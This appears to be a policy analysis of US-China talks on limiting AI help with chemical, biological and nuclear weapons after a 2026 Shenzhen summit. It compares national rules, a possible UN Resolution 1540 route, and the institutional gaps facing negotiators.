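The American and Chinese governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent told CNBC after returning from Shenzhen that the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. The report does not present this as an agreement or limit it to the armed forces.

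Even in Bessent's version, the agreement would not restrict weapons capabilities in models. A scientist who asks a model for help with a pathogen would satisfy the rule, because a human is making the decisions.

On the same trip, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position leaves room for a narrow deal with China, but probably not for a new international inspection agency.

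### American rules

The United States has the most experience of testing models for weapons risks, through its national laboratories and NIST's testing centre. Almost all of this testing depends on developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and GCSP notes that the order explicitly rejects compulsory licences.

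The order also focuses on hacking. According to Asia Society, a classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers. A model that was excellent at virology but ordinary at hacking might therefore not be covered. The strongest general models tend to be good at both, so this gap matters most for specialised biological design tools.

The clearest American rules on AI help with CBRN weapons are state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both include such help among the disasters they aim to prevent. GCSP reports that California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights, and that New York requires companies to report within about 72 hours. These laws make it easier for officials to learn of a problem, but they do not bar companies from releasing models above a set level of biological capability.

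US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft in June that would define the most powerful models partly by the computing power used to train them. Other members later proposed stronger bills, but none had become law by early December 2026. An American president who promised China to keep dangerous models off the market would therefore have trouble pointing to a domestic law that required companies to comply.

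Asia Society reports that in mid-2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared that adversaries and non-state actors would defeat the model's safeguards. Anthropic has since made a later version, Fable 5.2, generally available commercially. The episode suggests that the US government can already restrict access to a model quickly when it wants to. But export controls are a poor basis for a reciprocal agreement, because they treat foreigners, including the other party's citizens, as the danger.

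### Chinese rules

China's most detailed official statement is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. Version 2.0 describes the problem in terms very similar to the American ones. It warns that training data contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that extremists or terrorists could use AI to turn that knowledge into a weapon.

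The 2024 version also advised developers to select training data strictly, to exclude sensitive data about these weapons. Because China has already recommended data filtering in an official document, a proposal to filter training data is easier to present in Beijing as an extension of Chinese policy than as an American demand.

The framework is guidance, however, so companies can depart from it without breaking the law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the compulsory security assessment of public AI services and could add a test for weapons capabilities. But much of the assessment concerns political and other unlawful content. A rule about public services in China also does not necessarily cover model weights that people download abroad, which a promise to other countries would have to include.

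### Britain, the EU and Russia

The EU comes closest to a binding rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice published in July 2025 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four categories that developers should always examine. The Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, so a Chinese developer could face the same duty as an American one. It exempts military and national security uses, and any agreement between the United States and China probably would too.

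Britain has concentrated on testing. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government put the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study. That month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. Britain declined partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. So governments do not divide simply into Western ones that want rules on AI and a Chinese one that resists them.

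Russia has been more reluctant. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject at all, and said experts might need years of debate first. Russia can veto any Council resolution, so it would at least have to acquiesce to any agreement that relied on the Council.

### A role for the United Nations

China wants the UN to be the main forum, and its ambassador supported a central coordinating role for it at the same 2023 meeting. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, calls on countries to work together against terrorists' misuse of AI. Asia Society says that Xi has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and that Beijing will try to route any bilateral talks through such forums.

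The United States has rejected that approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that it totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed it, but two months later Trump still opposed global regulation.

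Governments may be able to work around this disagreement by using Resolution 1540, a binding resolution that the Council adopted unanimously in 2004. It forbids states to support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to control related materials, which it defines to include technology on national control lists. A government could add the weights of sufficiently dangerous models to its own list and report this under the resolution, without a new treaty or UN body.

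Using Resolution 1540 would suit China's preference for the UN and might be tolerable to the United States, since each state would write its own list. But each state could also set its own threshold or leave models off the list altogether. The resolution could provide a legal basis for an agreement between the two countries and a way to extend it to other states, but the two would still have to agree on the test and the limit themselves.

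### Nobody with the whole job

Asia Society argues that the next talks face a practical obstacle besides distrust. An agreement on frontier models needs people who can test the models, people with authority over national security and people with access to the leaders who make the decisions, and neither government has brought all three groups together in one institution.

| Task | United States | China |
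|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | NIST's testing centre, plus the national laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| Clear models for the public | No agency with a general power | CAC |
| Judge security threats | National Security Agency and other agencies | State security, public security and the armed forces |
| Negotiate | Treasury and the State Department | Vice-Premier He and the Foreign Ministry |

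Bessent leads for the United States because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. This gives the talks a senior official whom Trump trusts, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and Bessent's staff is small. In China, the Foreign Ministry can negotiate but cannot direct the security agencies, the armed forces or the CAC. Asia Society points out that the officials with the most influence over Xi's view of AI may rarely meet Americans.

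Suppose American testers find that a newly published Chinese model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. NIST's testing centre would have to persuade the security agencies to let it share the finding, parts of which would be classified. The Treasury or the State Department would then pass it to a Chinese official, who would need an institute that could reproduce the result and was cleared to handle it. The CAC could be expected to act against the company only after all this, and by then thousands of people might have downloaded the weights.

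Asia Society's example, the failure in Geneva, is less convincing. It says the talks lacked technical expertise and did not survive the change of American president because diplomats and White House staff had run them. But the Carnegie Endowment says the Americans brought technical experts, and that the problem was that China had come to discuss something else. If so, a better American institution would not have made the meeting succeed. The two governments also agreed on the Lima statement later that year without a new institution, though it did not require anyone to test anything.

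The obstacle probably matters little for a joint declaration but a lot for any promise that depends on tests. It is easier to remove than distrust, because each government can appoint a lead body without the other's permission. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years. It thinks CBRN risks may be the easiest place to start technical exchanges, because neither country wants these capabilities to spread to others, whereas in talks about hacking each side accuses the other of attacking it.

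### Hopeful and sceptical readings

GCSP makes the strongest case for optimism. It finds that governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, a danger almost none of them disputes. Many also favour testing models before release and reporting incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly consider the dialogue agreed in Beijing a significant result that got too little attention.

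The talks offer some evidence of this convergence. In May 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that China and the United States exchange methods for evaluating models and reports of safety incidents. By November, Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, was describing nearly the same agenda. Since a Chinese academic and a senior American official both find the idea acceptable, it has a reasonable chance of surviving if relations worsen.

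But GCSP counts laws, drafts, voluntary frameworks and one company's policy as signs of the same trend. Governments can share a worry without accepting any limit on their own companies. The proposed common threshold for frontier models, between 10^26 and 10^27 training operations, is also too high for this purpose. It is at least ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework, which is itself too high to cover DeepSeek-V3.

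Sceptics see competition between the United States and China as an obstacle. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, and Bessent said afterwards that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Some American critics fear that talks could backfire. According to Semafor, the dispute over this does not divide neatly along party lines.

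The sceptics are right about what the summits have achieved so far. Their argument is weaker about the prospects for a narrow agreement on public models, which would require each country to give up much less than slowing down would. The Carnegie Endowment, which sits between the two camps, rejects a grand bargain and any deal that trades chips for safety promises, but it does not conclude that dialogue is useless.

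Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make modest progress there, without settling any of the harder disputes, by naming who will answer the incident channel and saying that the theft of a model with weapons capabilities counts as an incident.
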